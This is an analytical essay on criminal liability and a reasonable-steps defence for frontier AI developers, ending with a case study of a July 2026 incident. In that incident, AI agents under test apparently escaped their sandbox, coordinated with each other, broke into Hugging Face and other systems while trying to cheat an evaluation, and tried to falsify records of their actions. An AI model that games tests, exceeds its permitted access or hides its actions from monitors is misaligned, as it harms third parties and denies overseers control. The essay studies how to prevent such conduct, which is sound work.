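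The proposed offences appear in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, a list of motions for the later debate. It would have been an offence to create or supply a chatbot that produced language promoting terrorism or real-world violence. A second offence would have covered illegal content and, for users under 18, content harmful to children. Providers would also have committed an offence if they failed to assess or deal with these risks. The maximum sentence would have been five years in prison.

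Anyone charged could avoid conviction by proving that they had taken reasonable steps to avoid the offence, including a written risk assessment, and had given users an accessible way to report such content. The police, the regulator Ofcom and people testing a product's safety had separate defences.

These offences depended on what a chatbot produced, so prosecutors would not have had to show that anyone was hurt. They could have acted much earlier than under Slabe's proposal, but a single dangerous answer could have been enough to start a case. The offences also applied to providers of any size.

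In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Kidron argued that families had no recourse. She said the police do not recognise a chatbot as a person, so "there is no perpetrator to pursue". She had little confidence in the Online Safety Act, the UK's main law on harmful online content, and said its enforcement had so far produced one fine of £55,000. The government preferred to extend that Act to more chatbots through regulations. Lord Hanson, the minister, said he shared her aim and disagreed only about the most effective and enforceable way to achieve it.

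The House of Commons rejected the chatbot offences on 14 April (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*). Two days later Kidron asked the Lords to insist on them. She complained that the government had offered "process, not action", but lost the vote by 115 to 121 (UK Parliament).

The bill became law on 29 April, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Section 248 lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to AI services by regulation, to deal with illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI to commit certain serious crimes. They must report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have put draft regulations before Parliament by then. The new Act also created offences for AI tools that produce child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images of real people. These offences cover particular kinds of tool and do not depend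 on whether the developer of a general-purpose model was careful.

The government was right to criticise the drafting. One paragraph, as printed, would have required companion chatbots to suggest that users' relationships with them should be exclusive, presumably the opposite of what its supporters wanted. But such errors are easy to fix. The votes show that MPs preferred a regulator to prosecutors, but not that a reasonable-steps defence would be unworkable for AI.

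### A catastrophe may exceed any penalty

Slabe's offence would apply only after serious harm. The Future of Life Institute's bill describes catastrophes too large for any victim to absorb or insure against, and a developer may be unable to pay for them either. Once the damage exceeds a company's assets, a larger disaster costs it nothing more. Skansen was convicted over far smaller harm and received no punishment because it had no assets. Strict liability is also limited by what the developer can pay after the harm occurs.

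Slabe answers that the threat of prosecution would improve precautions beforehand. This is more plausible if courts hear cases about smaller harms first. If legislators adopted the institute's threshold of 100 deaths, the first trial might come only after a catastrophe. A lower threshold would let courts examine a developer's safeguards after a serious but limited incident.

Even then, the offence could not stop a developer from releasing an obviously too dangerous model, whereas a permit requirement or an injunction under a duty like the one in SB 1047 could. Slabe would also allow strict penalties for missing a reporting deadline or releasing a model without a required audit. The timing objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on his offence alone, but it does little to justify rejecting it.

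### Proving what the model contributed

Under Slabe's offence, the prosecution would have to prove that the AI system "caused or materially contributed to" the harm. This should be fairly easy if an agent broke into a server by itself and the developer kept records of its actions. It is much harder when a person asked the model for help, because the court has to work out what that person could have done without the model.

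A chatbot that gives an attacker instructions also found in a library book has probably made little difference, but it may make a large one if it then spends two hours correcting the attacker's mistakes. Slabe's offence would need an exclusion like SB 1047's for information that is easy to get elsewhere. It would also have to state whether a developer can be responsible for a user's deliberate crime, since courts often treat a crime by someone else as breaking the chain of causation.

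Strict liability also raises these questions. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, a victim does not have to prove fault but must still show that the model caused the harm.

The evidence would also depend on how a developer offers its model. A company that runs the model on its own servers may have a record of the conversation, but one that releases the weights for anyone to download usually has none. Prosecutors would therefore find it easiest to convict developers that kept good records, unless the law required every company that hosts a model to keep them.

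### Who should have to prove it

Slabe describes his proposed offence as negligence with the burden of proof reversed. A developer could be convicted when the evidence about its precautions was evenly balanced, which is a serious matter in criminal law. He justifies this by arguing that "the onus sits where the evidence sits, with the company." The developer knows which tests it ran, which warnings its staff raised and why it went ahead.

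This argument is strongest when the developer faces a private victim who has no access to its files. A prosecutor can often compel a company to hand over documents, as the Serious Fraud Office can in the UK. But documents may not show why a developer thought a test result was safe to ignore. A prosecutor might need years and a team of specialists to reconstruct that decision, so it seems reasonable to ask the developer to explain it.

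Putting the same burden on an employee who could go to prison would be less reasonable. The Lords amendments would have done this, since they applied to any person charged. Parliament decided against a reversed burden for individual bankers in 2016 but has kept it for companies accused of failing to prevent bribery. An AI offence could divide the burden in the same way, requiring the company to prove that it took precautions and the prosecution to prove any individual's guilt.

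### Small and open-weight developers

Nobody can yet tell developers what counts as taking safety seriously enough, so Slabe is too optimistic in writing that a lab which does so would have "little to worry about". A large company can pay for lawyers, outside testers and detailed records, but a small one might decide not to release a useful model.

The simplest answer is to exempt small developers. The UK fraud offence that Slabe adapts covers only large organisations, though he does not specify a size limit for his own version. The Future of Life Institute's bill would apply only to developers that have done a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, and it exempts universities and companies that only build products on someone else's model. A training threshold could miss smaller models that are just as dangerous, which was one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047.

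Large developers that release open weights cannot then monitor how people use the model, repair it or take it back, and users may remove its safeguards. Under the institute's bill, these developers would be strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from the released model or any model derived from it. A reasonable-steps defence would be less strict, because a developer could defend itself by showing that it had tested what the model could do with its safeguards removed and had found no serious danger.

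If those tests did reveal a serious danger, the only reasonable precaution might be to keep the weights private. The law would then deter an open release, as it should when a developer knows that a model could help cause a catastrophe and could never be recalled once released. Cases where the tests were inconclusive are harder, and the result would depend on how much uncertainty a court thought a careful developer could accept.

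## What the enforcement cases imply for a frontier developer

No court has yet decided what precautions a careful frontier developer would take. The six main enforcement cases are the best available guide to how a court might decide.

| Case | Who had to prove what | Moment judged | For the defendant | Against the defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skansen, convicted in 2018 | The company, that its procedures were adequate | The time of the bribery | Small office, general policies on honesty, invoice approvals, one payment stopped | No anti-bribery policy, training or responsible manager; few records |
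| Ultra, settled in 2026 | The company, but it conceded the point | 2011–12 and 2016–17 | Some effort at prevention; later reforms and co-operation | No formal risk assessment, missing approvals, an outdated threshold |
| Pottage, cleared in 2012 | The regulator, that his conduct was unreasonable | His first ten months in the job | Dealt with incidents as they arose and consulted specialists | Serious flaws in the business; a full review only in July 2007 |
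| Abarca, settled in 2023 | The regulator, that he had not taken reasonable steps | March 2016 to April 2018 | Helped to postpone the migration; the bank had an elaborate assurance process | Relied on a supplier's letter; no formal reassessment after earlier problems |
| Australian Clinical Labs (ACL), agreed penalty in 2025 | The regulator, but the company admitted the breach | December 2021 to July 2022 | A security programme approved before the attack; co-operation | Weak inherited systems, an untrained response leader, reliance on a contractor's limited work |
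| Capita, settled in 2025 | The regulator, that its security was not appropriate | May 2018 to March 2023 for its network; from September 2022 for its alerts | Admissions, and help for the people affected | A known weakness left open, slow responses, untested systems |

Only Pottage's good points won a case. Skansen's good points are arguments that the jury apparently rejected, and the other four's helped them get a settlement or a smaller penalty.

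### What the cases have in common

In most of the cases, somebody in the organisation already had information that should have prompted action. Capita had its testers' reports, Abarca had a report on the early failures, and ACL knew how little its contractor had examined. Pottage won largely because the tribunal found that too little was apparent to him at the time. The most damaging evidence against an AI developer would therefore probably be a warning it received and did not act on.

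Written controls also failed because people ignored them or nobody checked. Ultra's approval forms and Capita's policy on sharing test reports are both examples.

Nobody escaped liability through repairs made after the event. But none of the published decisions rests on the harm alone either.

### Where they differ

The burden of proof probably decided neither case, although Skansen and Pottage's regulator each bore it and lost. Skansen had so little in place that it would have struggled under either rule, and the tribunal positively found that Pottage had taken reasonable steps. The burden would matter more in a closer case.

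Only those two defendants contested whether they had taken reasonable steps. The other four accepted the authority's view, usually in return for a lower penalty, so their cases may suggest a stricter standard than a court would apply. RPC points out that in the one contested case with published reasons, it did not matter that the manager could have done more.

The cases also involve different kinds of wrongdoer. Outsiders broke into the systems of ACL and Capita, which resembles a customer misusing an AI model. At Skansen and Ultra, people working for each company got round its controls, which is closer to an AI agent exceeding its instructions inside a developer's own network.

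Ten precautions follow from these cases, some with firmer support than others. A court would probably judge them as a whole, as Halley did in the ACL case, so a flaw in one need not defeat a developer's defence.

### A dated risk assessment before training, internal use and release

Ultra had no formal process for assessing its bribery risks. A frontier developer needs to assess a model at least three times because the risks change. Thieves could steal the model once it is trained. Staff may then give it access to the company's code and computers, and any customer can try to misuse it after release.

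The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, written for its 2023 AI safety summit, set out a list of voluntary practices. These included assessments before both development and deployment, which were to cover unlikely but severe harms.

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its tests and safeguards. This is good evidence of an assessment before release, provided that the tests finished before the company decided to go ahead. An assessment written after the decision, like one of Ultra's approval forms, cannot have informed it. A system card is weaker evidence about training and internal use, which may have started months earlier. The regular risk reports that Anthropic promised in February 2026 could fill part of this gap, as could the summaries of internal risks that large developers send to California.

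### Safeguards fitted to the model

ACL's playbooks for responding to cyberattacks recommended steps for technologies that the attacked systems did not use. A developer could make a similar mistake by applying the safeguards it built for a chatbot to a model that can run code for hours. A filter on dangerous answers does little to stop an agent from deleting files.

Capita's case suggests a more specific precaution, which is to give AI agents only the access their tasks require. The intruder took over a service account, meaning an account used by software rather than a person, that had an administrator's powers over a whole section of the network. The ICO cited Microsoft's guidance that such accounts should have only the privileges their software needs. Similarly, an AI agent that fixes bugs in one program doesn't need access to the company's model weights.

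The best evidence would be tests of the safeguards on the model itself, with the tools and permissions its users will have. Results from its predecessor, or from a version without tools, would count for less. A developer could still choose an unusual safeguard, since the ICO was willing to accept an equivalent to the tiered accounts that Capita lacked.

### Known weaknesses fixed by a deadline

This item has some of the strongest support, because Capita's testers had reported a weakness seven months before the attack and part of its network still had it. The ICO describes the usual options after such a report: reducing the risk, removing its cause, transferring some of it to someone else, or accepting it and planning for the consequences.

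When a tester finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards, the developer should record how serious it is, who will fix it and by when. If the developer decides not to fix it, it should record who made that decision and why. It should also check its other models for the same flaw. After the Capita case, the Information Commissioner's Office advised companies to share the findings of security tests across the whole organisation.

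Release dates make these deadlines harder to meet. According to the PRA, TSB's revised migration plan emphasised testing, but the bank soon fell behind and departed from some of its critical testing plans to stay on schedule. A developer that has not fixed a serious weakness by release day could delay the release, disable the dangerous feature or limit access. It would have trouble defending a full release by arguing that a fix was on the way.

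A second test showing that the repair works would be good evidence. Many developers run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws. A bounty helps the defence only if the developer can show what it did about those flaws.

### Monitoring with a response time

Capita took 58 hours to isolate a device after an alert. A developer that scans its users' conversations for signs of an attack, or watches its own AI agents, also needs people who can act on the alerts at night and at weekends.

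A frontier developer cannot leave incident handling entirely to a contractor. Halley criticised ACL for relying too much on outside firms and lacking adequate procedures to detect and respond to incidents itself.

The right response time depends on how quickly the harm could happen. A one-hour response was about average for security services like Capita's, but an AI agent with wide access could do a lot of damage in that time. A reasonable developer would probably need a system that automatically pauses such an agent until a person has checked it.

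Records of actual response times and drill results would count as evidence. A published target alone would not be enough, and a developer that regularly missed its target would give the other side an argument, as Capita did. The developer also has to keep its logs long enough to investigate an incident, which ACL's inherited firewalls did not do.

### A named executive

Skansen had put nobody in charge of preventing bribery. TSB did better, because its risk register named Abarca as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt services.

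At a frontier developer, the named person should report directly to the board, as Ultra's new chief compliance officer does, and should have the power to delay a release. A signed release decision that sets out the executive's doubts, and how staff resolved them, would be strong evidence. An executive's name on an organisation chart would prove little, especially if their bonus depended on releasing the model on time.

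None of the six cases turned on the lack of a named executive, so this item has less direct support than fixing known weaknesses.

### Outside testing that the developer questions

Abarca and ACL were wrong to accept outside firms' results without asking enough about the limits of those results, though using the firms was not itself wrong. ACL's contractor spent 44.5 hours on its investigation and stopped looking for stolen data the day before it delivered its report. At TSB, the supplier that built the new platform was also responsible for testing it, together with its own suppliers.

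A developer that hires outside testers should find out a few basic things before relying on them:

- Which version of the model did they have, and for how long?
- Could they turn off its safeguards to see what it was capable of?
- What did they not have time to test?
- Has the model changed since they finished?

The testers' full report would be useful evidence, and more useful alongside the developer's questions and the answers to them. A contract with an auditor, like the one the White House Accord calls for, would not be enough.

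If a developer asks competent testers sensible questions and gets reassuring answers, it should have a good argument that it took reasonable steps, even if the answers turn out to be wrong. Pottage had a similar argument about relying on his specialists.

### Checks on deployers and contractors

Ultra gave too little attention to its agents and joint ventures. For a frontier developer, the nearest equivalents are contractors and deployers, the companies that build products on its models. The developer would need to check them even if they belonged to its own corporate group, just as the PRA expected TSB to assess a supplier in its own group carefully.

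Kierans and colleagues find a stricter precedent in nuclear power, where operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' own security was inadequate. They propose that AI companies likewise stay responsible when others misuse their systems. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear operators do not sell the public access to their reactors.

A developer with very many business customers cannot investigate them all. It can check the identity and purpose of those who want the riskiest access, such as a security firm asking for a model with fewer safeguards, and monitor the rest for signs of misuse. Contractors who can access the model weights need the closest checks.

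Records of customers the developer refused or cut off would be persuasive evidence that its checks, unlike Ultra's check on its Algerian agent, have consequences.

### Staff reporting channels

According to the Crown Court at Southwark's *Serious Fraud Office v Ultra Electronics Holdings* (2026), Ultra began investigating its Algerian projects after a business partner of one of the agents threatened to sue over unpaid fees and mentioned "dubious" payments. Staff had voiced doubts about the Omani deal years earlier. Skansen's staff had no documented way to take a concern past senior managers.

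At an AI company, the engineers who run the tests may see a problem first, while their managers want to release the model. The engineers need a way to reach the board or someone else outside their management chain. SB 53 already requires large developers in California to provide an anonymous reporting channel.

The best evidence that a reporting channel works would be a report that changed a decision. An unused channel is ambiguous, since staff may have no concerns or may not trust it. The legal support for having a channel is fairly thin, because Skansen's prosecutors put little emphasis on the gap, but a channel costs very little.

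### Review when capabilities change

Ultra and TSB both kept their old assessments after receiving new information. Ultra did not update its risk threshold when the index it was based on changed scale, and TSB did not formally reassess its supplier after the early failures.

This problem often arises with AI models, because a developer may give an existing model a web browser, or users may discover how to get much better results from it. The UK government suggested that developers reassess a model's risks when they substantially change it, for example by training it further or connecting it to new tools. It also suggested setting some thresholds low, so that developers have safeguards ready before a model becomes dangerous.

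A developer should decide in advance which events will trigger a review. Dated revisions after those events would be good evidence that it took reasonable steps. An annual review alone would not be good evidence, because a company may release several models in a year.

### Records made at the time

Skansen could not prove that its managers had talked to staff about bribery. Ultra had given some training, but its records of who attended were "limited and incomplete", according to the Serious Fraud Office. Capita did not tell the ICO why it had neither tiered accounts nor an equivalent. When the ICO asked for its latest internal security assessments of the affected business units, Capita did not supply them and explained that it had been moving to a new method. A company that changes its assessment method should keep the results from the old one.

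For an AI model, the useful records include the raw test results, the exact version tested, the reasons for releasing it and any disagreement among staff. Kierans and colleagues also want developers to document how they traded one risk against another. They cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers suggesting that thorough governance records can reduce a nuclear operator's liability. That research shows only what those professionals expect, but it is consistent with the outcome of the Skansen case.

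Honest records can also count against the company that made them, as a consultant's report did against Optus. Keeping fewer records to avoid this would be a poor strategy under a reasonable-steps defence, because the developer has to prove its case and would lack the evidence to do so.

### Safety cases as evidence

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear industry uses safety cases, and Kierans and colleagues cite several efforts to adapt them to AI.

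Suppose a developer wants to let its staff use a new model to write code. The main claim of its safety case is that this will not lead to serious harm. The developer could argue that the model cannot cause such harm, or that controls on the model would stop an attempt in time. It then has to break the argument into smaller claims and give evidence for each. One claim might be that its monitoring would catch the model trying to copy its own weights, and the evidence might come from an exercise in which testers try to get past the monitoring.

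This format suits a reasonable-steps defence because the developer writes down, before anything goes wrong, roughly what it would later have to prove. It can also expose a poorly supported claim. If TSB's 972-page memo had put the evidence next to the claim that the supplier was ready, a director might have noticed how much that claim depended on one letter.

The company writing a safety case usually wants to go ahead, so the safety case should include the best evidence against its conclusion and state which discoveries would invalidate it. Someone independent should also review it.

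The tests may also fail to support a confident claim. The UK government warned in 2023 that developers were unlikely to be able to define tests that reliably detect every identified risk. A model that can recognise a test may behave better during it than afterwards. A court should accept a safety case as good evidence of how the developer reasoned, but should still examine whether that reasoning was sound.

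### The cost-benefit test

These ten items leave open how much a developer has to spend on them. American courts sometimes answer this question for negligence with a formula from the judge Learned Hand, who set it out in 1947 in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution and

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Most precautions only reduce a risk, so the useful comparison is with the *reduction* in expected loss:

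B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

Here P₀ is the probability without the precaution and P₁ is the probability with it. The burden includes money spent on staff and software, as well as the benefits lost when a filter blocks legitimate medical questions or a delay keeps a useful model off the market.

A court would use the probability of harm that a reasonable developer would have estimated at the time. A developer could not rely on a sincere belief that its model was harmless if its own tests suggested otherwise.

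### Why industry custom does not settle the matter

A developer might reply that none of its competitors takes the precaution either, but Hand rejected this kind of argument in 1932. Kierans and colleagues say the court found a tugboat in breach of its duty because it had no working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one. They say the court compared the cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo. Strictly, the value of the cargo should be multiplied by the chance of losing it, but a radio was cheap enough that this probably made little difference.

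Industry custom still matters as evidence. The ICO used the response times of 16 other security services to show that Capita's response time was unreasonable. A developer that does less than its competitors will have to explain why. Matching them is a reasonable starting point for a defence but does not guarantee that it will succeed.

Industry custom should probably carry less weight in frontier AI than in most industries, because the few companies that set it are racing each other. If they all neglected an inexpensive safeguard, that would show only that they were all at fault. If one developer adopts the safeguard, it can also weaken the others' defence by showing that the safeguard is practical.

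Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as NIST's risk management framework, already carry legal force through negligence law. "Legal force" is a little strong, since a court can consider a voluntary standard without treating it as binding. But a developer that ignored one would be taking a legal risk.

### The stricter British safety rule

British workplace safety law requires more than Hand's formula. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a fatal mine collapse, the Court of Appeal interpreted this to mean that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is *grossly* disproportionate to the risk. A precaution is therefore still compulsory if it costs somewhat more than the harm it is expected to prevent. In a prosecution, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have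 done more.

The courts have not fixed a ratio for gross disproportion. The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, has cited multiples from about 2 for low risks to the public to 10 for high ones.

The UK government's 2023 menu of practices mentioned a similar test for frontier AI, under which a developer might accept a risk only after reducing it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable".

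This rule seems better than Hand's formula for catastrophic risks. The developer estimates the risk and has a reason to underestimate it, while most of the harm would fall on other people. A margin in favour of safety partly corrects for that. But the rule could delay useful models for small gains in safety. It is also hard to reconcile with Halley's view that a company need not take every reasonable step, so a legislature that wanted the stricter rule should state it expressly.

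### An example with numbers

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could help someone attack a power grid, and such an attack would cause $10 billion of damage. The developer could add a monitoring system, with staff on call, that would halve the probability of an attack. The system would cost $15 million over the model's lifetime, including revenue lost from customers it wrongly blocked.

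The developer's best guess is that, without the system, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack. Halving it would avoid an expected loss of $5 million:

(0.001 − 0.0005) × $10 billion = $5 million

The system costs three times as much as it saves, so the developer could leave it out under Hand's formula but would have to install it under the British rule, with a multiple of 10 for a high risk.

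But suppose the developer's guess could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

| Chance of an attack without the system | Expected loss avoided | Cost compared with loss avoided | Required under Hand's formula? | Required under the British rule, with a multiple of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.5 million | 30 times | No | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5 million | 3 times | No | Yes |
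| 1 in 100 | $50 million | 0.3 times | Yes | Yes |

The developer should consider all three rows, not just the middle one. If the three probabilities are equally plausible, the average loss avoided is $18.5 million, which is more than the system costs, so Hand's formula would require the system in this case too. The highest estimate accounts for most of that average, so being very unsure about a risk can justify more precaution than a confident estimate in the middle of the range.

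The uncertainty also makes testing valuable. If the developer installs the system without knowing which row is right, its expected net benefit is $3.5 million. With a perfect test, the developer would install the system only if the bottom row were right, and its average net benefit would be about $11.7 million. The test would be worth the difference, about $8 million. Real tests are worth less because they are less informative, but a developer that skipped a $1 million test in this position would need a good explanation.

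The calculation becomes much less helpful as the possible loss grows. With a loss of $1 trillion, even the middle estimate would justify spending up to $500 million on the same system. The whole dispute would then be about whether 1 in 1,000 was a sensible guess, and experts' estimates could easily differ by more than a factor of ten. A court might learn more from how the developer reached its estimate than from the figure.

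Many of the precautions missing in the enforcement cases would have cost far less than this monitoring system. Skansen could have emailed its staff a policy, Ultra could have updated one number, and Abarca could have asked for an updated letter. Even on the lowest estimate, a $50,000 precaution that halved the risk in the example would be worth ten times its cost. Courts would need the arithmetic mainly to judge expensive decisions, such as whether to delay a release for months or keep a model's weights private.

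## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach tested against the standard

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable. But OpenAI, Hugging Face and a group of outside investigators have published accounts of the breach, which give a fairly good idea of how each side would argue the case.

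The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI explains in its technical report of 26 August that it was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. It had switched off some of the safeguards used in its commercial products to measure the most the models could do. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with each other.

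*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

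The agents were trying to cheat on the test. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role on 21 July, it said the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked.

For a reasonable-steps defence, the weeks before the breach matter more than these details. OpenAI's report gives the following sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
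|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training get round limits on internet access, and an internal team notices some of this at around the same time |
| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
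| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by a new route |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity leads OpenAI back to ExploitGym |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Most of this sequence relies on OpenAI's own account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, largely using AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but had free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

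The investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July. It left out the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's response, the two things a court would most want to know about.

### What OpenAI could have foreseen

OpenAI could have foreseen that its agents would try to cheat. It describes reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, as a long-standing problem. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) also points out that, a few months before the breach, METR had reported that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks.

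The test made cheating more likely. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved, some of which may be impossible. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also trained the research model to keep working on hard problems and to collaborate with other agents.

It would have been much harder to predict that hundreds of agents would work together to attack an outside company. One of the outside investigators wrote an article for Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The investigator's surprise is useful evidence for OpenAI, but the investigators began work before OpenAI had revealed many of the earlier incidents. Somebody who had seen agents get onto the internet in May and take over an internal service in June should have been less surprised.

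OpenAI did not need to foresee the exact attack to be at fault, just as Peter Cummings, the HBOS banker, did not need to foresee the scale of the financial crisis.

### What it had assessed

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applied its risk assessments to released models, but only "in some cases" to models used internally. A research prototype could therefore have missed the assessment a commercial model would get. OpenAI had considered the risks of its test environment in general, including uncontrolled internet traffic, but it is unclear whether anyone assessed this model in this environment with these safeguards switched off. A dated document showing that someone had would help OpenAI a great deal.

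OpenAI also seems not to have reviewed its controls as its models changed. It says it balanced security and usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. After the breach, it re-examined the research model's training and found that the model had tried to probe and exploit its surroundings more often as training went on. If OpenAI had looked for this before the test, it would have had a strong reason to tighten the test environment's controls.

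Switching off the safeguards was defensible, because a developer needs to know what a model can do without them. But this left containment and monitoring as the main protections, and OpenAI did not monitor the test as it monitored some other uses of its models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs. Its technical report gives a slightly different account, that monitoring focused on staff using models to write code rather than on research. A court would need to establish which account is right.

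### What it did about the warnings

OpenAI quickly fixed the flaw it found on 5 July. Within about two days it had taken the compromised service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used and told the software's developer. This compares well with Capita, which left a known weakness open for months.

OpenAI treated the incident mainly as a software flaw, even though its agents had been coordinating with each other and attacking the company's own systems, and still had the same impossible tasks. OpenAI believed it had solved the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), but the agents were back on the internet the day after testing resumed.

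OpenAI's report says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at that time that the message board existed. But the company's own responders had traced the 27 June alert to agents using a message board. Axios reports that OpenAI cleared the board after the outage in early July. That is hard to reconcile with nobody in charge knowing about it, unless junior staff cleared it or it disappeared when they rebuilt the service.

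Either way, the company had the information, but it did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI has since promised to specify who can pause a test and which teams must respond when agents misbehave. Staff may well have been unsure about both in June, when the decision to let the test continue followed advice from whoever was on call. A named executive with the power to stop tests, or a better way for staff to report concerns, might have helped.

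### How fast it noticed and acted

When the alert came on 19 July, the agents had been on the internet for more than eleven days, and the attack on Hugging Face had been over for almost a week. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI's response to the alert was not especially fast either. Almost five hours later, agents were still gaining control of parts of its internal systems. Capita took much longer, at 58 hours, but AI agents work faster than most human intruders. OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a possible problem, and to have staff pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real one within another 30 minutes.

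OpenAI also took time to find everything that was running. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July it found and stopped another version.

OpenAI's technical records seem to have been good. It could reconstruct much of the agents' activity to the minute, whereas ACL's firewalls had kept only an hour of logs. A court would also want records of people's decisions, especially their reasons for continuing on 27 June and resuming on 7 July.

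### What it disclosed

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it discovered the link, and told the public a day later. ACL, by comparison, took 24 days to notify its regulator. OpenAI also brought in outside investigators and published a long report that included facts damaging to its own case.

OpenAI's early statements were less complete. Its 21 July announcement described the test environment as "highly isolated" and did not mention the earlier incidents. A week later, OpenAI added that the agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services.

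More incidents came out later. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI had stayed quiet for weeks about agents using the wiki as a message board. According to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, OpenAI replied that the incident was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and did not belong in a report on it. That is a fair reason to leave the incident out of the report, but it does not explain why OpenAI said nothing elsewhere. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists two further admissions, that agents leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and that they broke into a non-public Australian government Medicare portal.

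### Did the law require a report?

Probably not in the United States. Arnold and Llerena examined the incident under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which all define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same way. Since nobody was hurt, only the category for models that deceive their developer could apply, and Arnold and Llerena doubted that the incident met all three of its conditions:

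- **Deception:** In July, they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
- **Outside a test designed to provoke it:** They thought the incident arguably met this condition, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills and not to see whether agents would attack a real company.
- **Materially greater catastrophic risk:** They thought this was the hardest part to satisfy, since the breach injured nobody and caused limited financial harm.

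The case for deception became stronger in August, when Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions and had succeeded in small ways in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated. But the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use, and that it found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers. It is still doubtful that the third condition is met, although this is harder to dismiss now that OpenAI has called the agents' abilities a "critical shift in the security landscape".

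Even a mandatory report could have been very short, because these laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. Arnold and Llerena would rather base the duty to report on whether an incident reveals something unexpected, a dangerous capability or a security failure. They would also extend it to more incidents involving unreleased models. This seems right, because a regulator would have learned more from a short report about the events of May or June than from one about a breach Hugging Face had already disclosed.

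OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office about the breach, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. The article expresses doubt that EU law will always produce such reports.

### The case for the prosecution

A prosecutor would probably concentrate on OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July. OpenAI had just discovered that agents in this kind of test could take over one of its internal services. It resumed testing within two days, apparently without finding out why the agents had done this or what else they had been doing. The ICO did not excuse Capita for failing to connect reports from different parts of its business, and OpenAI's position looks similar.

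Waiting would also have placed little burden on OpenAI, because the research model was never going to be released and a few weeks' delay would not have held up a launch. OpenAI could have used the time to add monitoring. It says the system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, which is expensive across a whole company but much less so for one dangerous test.

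The prosecution could add that OpenAI is one of the world's leading experts on these risks. Pottage won partly because he was new to his job and his specialists had no material concerns, whereas OpenAI's specialists had found the problem themselves.

### The case for the defence

OpenAI would reply that it took seriously each warning it understood and fixed the flaw it knew about. The agents then escaped through a separate flaw that nobody had discovered. Halley held in the ACL case that a company does not have to find the best possible steps, and the tribunal in Pottage accepted that dealing with incidents one at a time can be reasonable. The events of May, June and July look like one problem in hindsight, but staff saw them as separate incidents in an enormous volume of activity.

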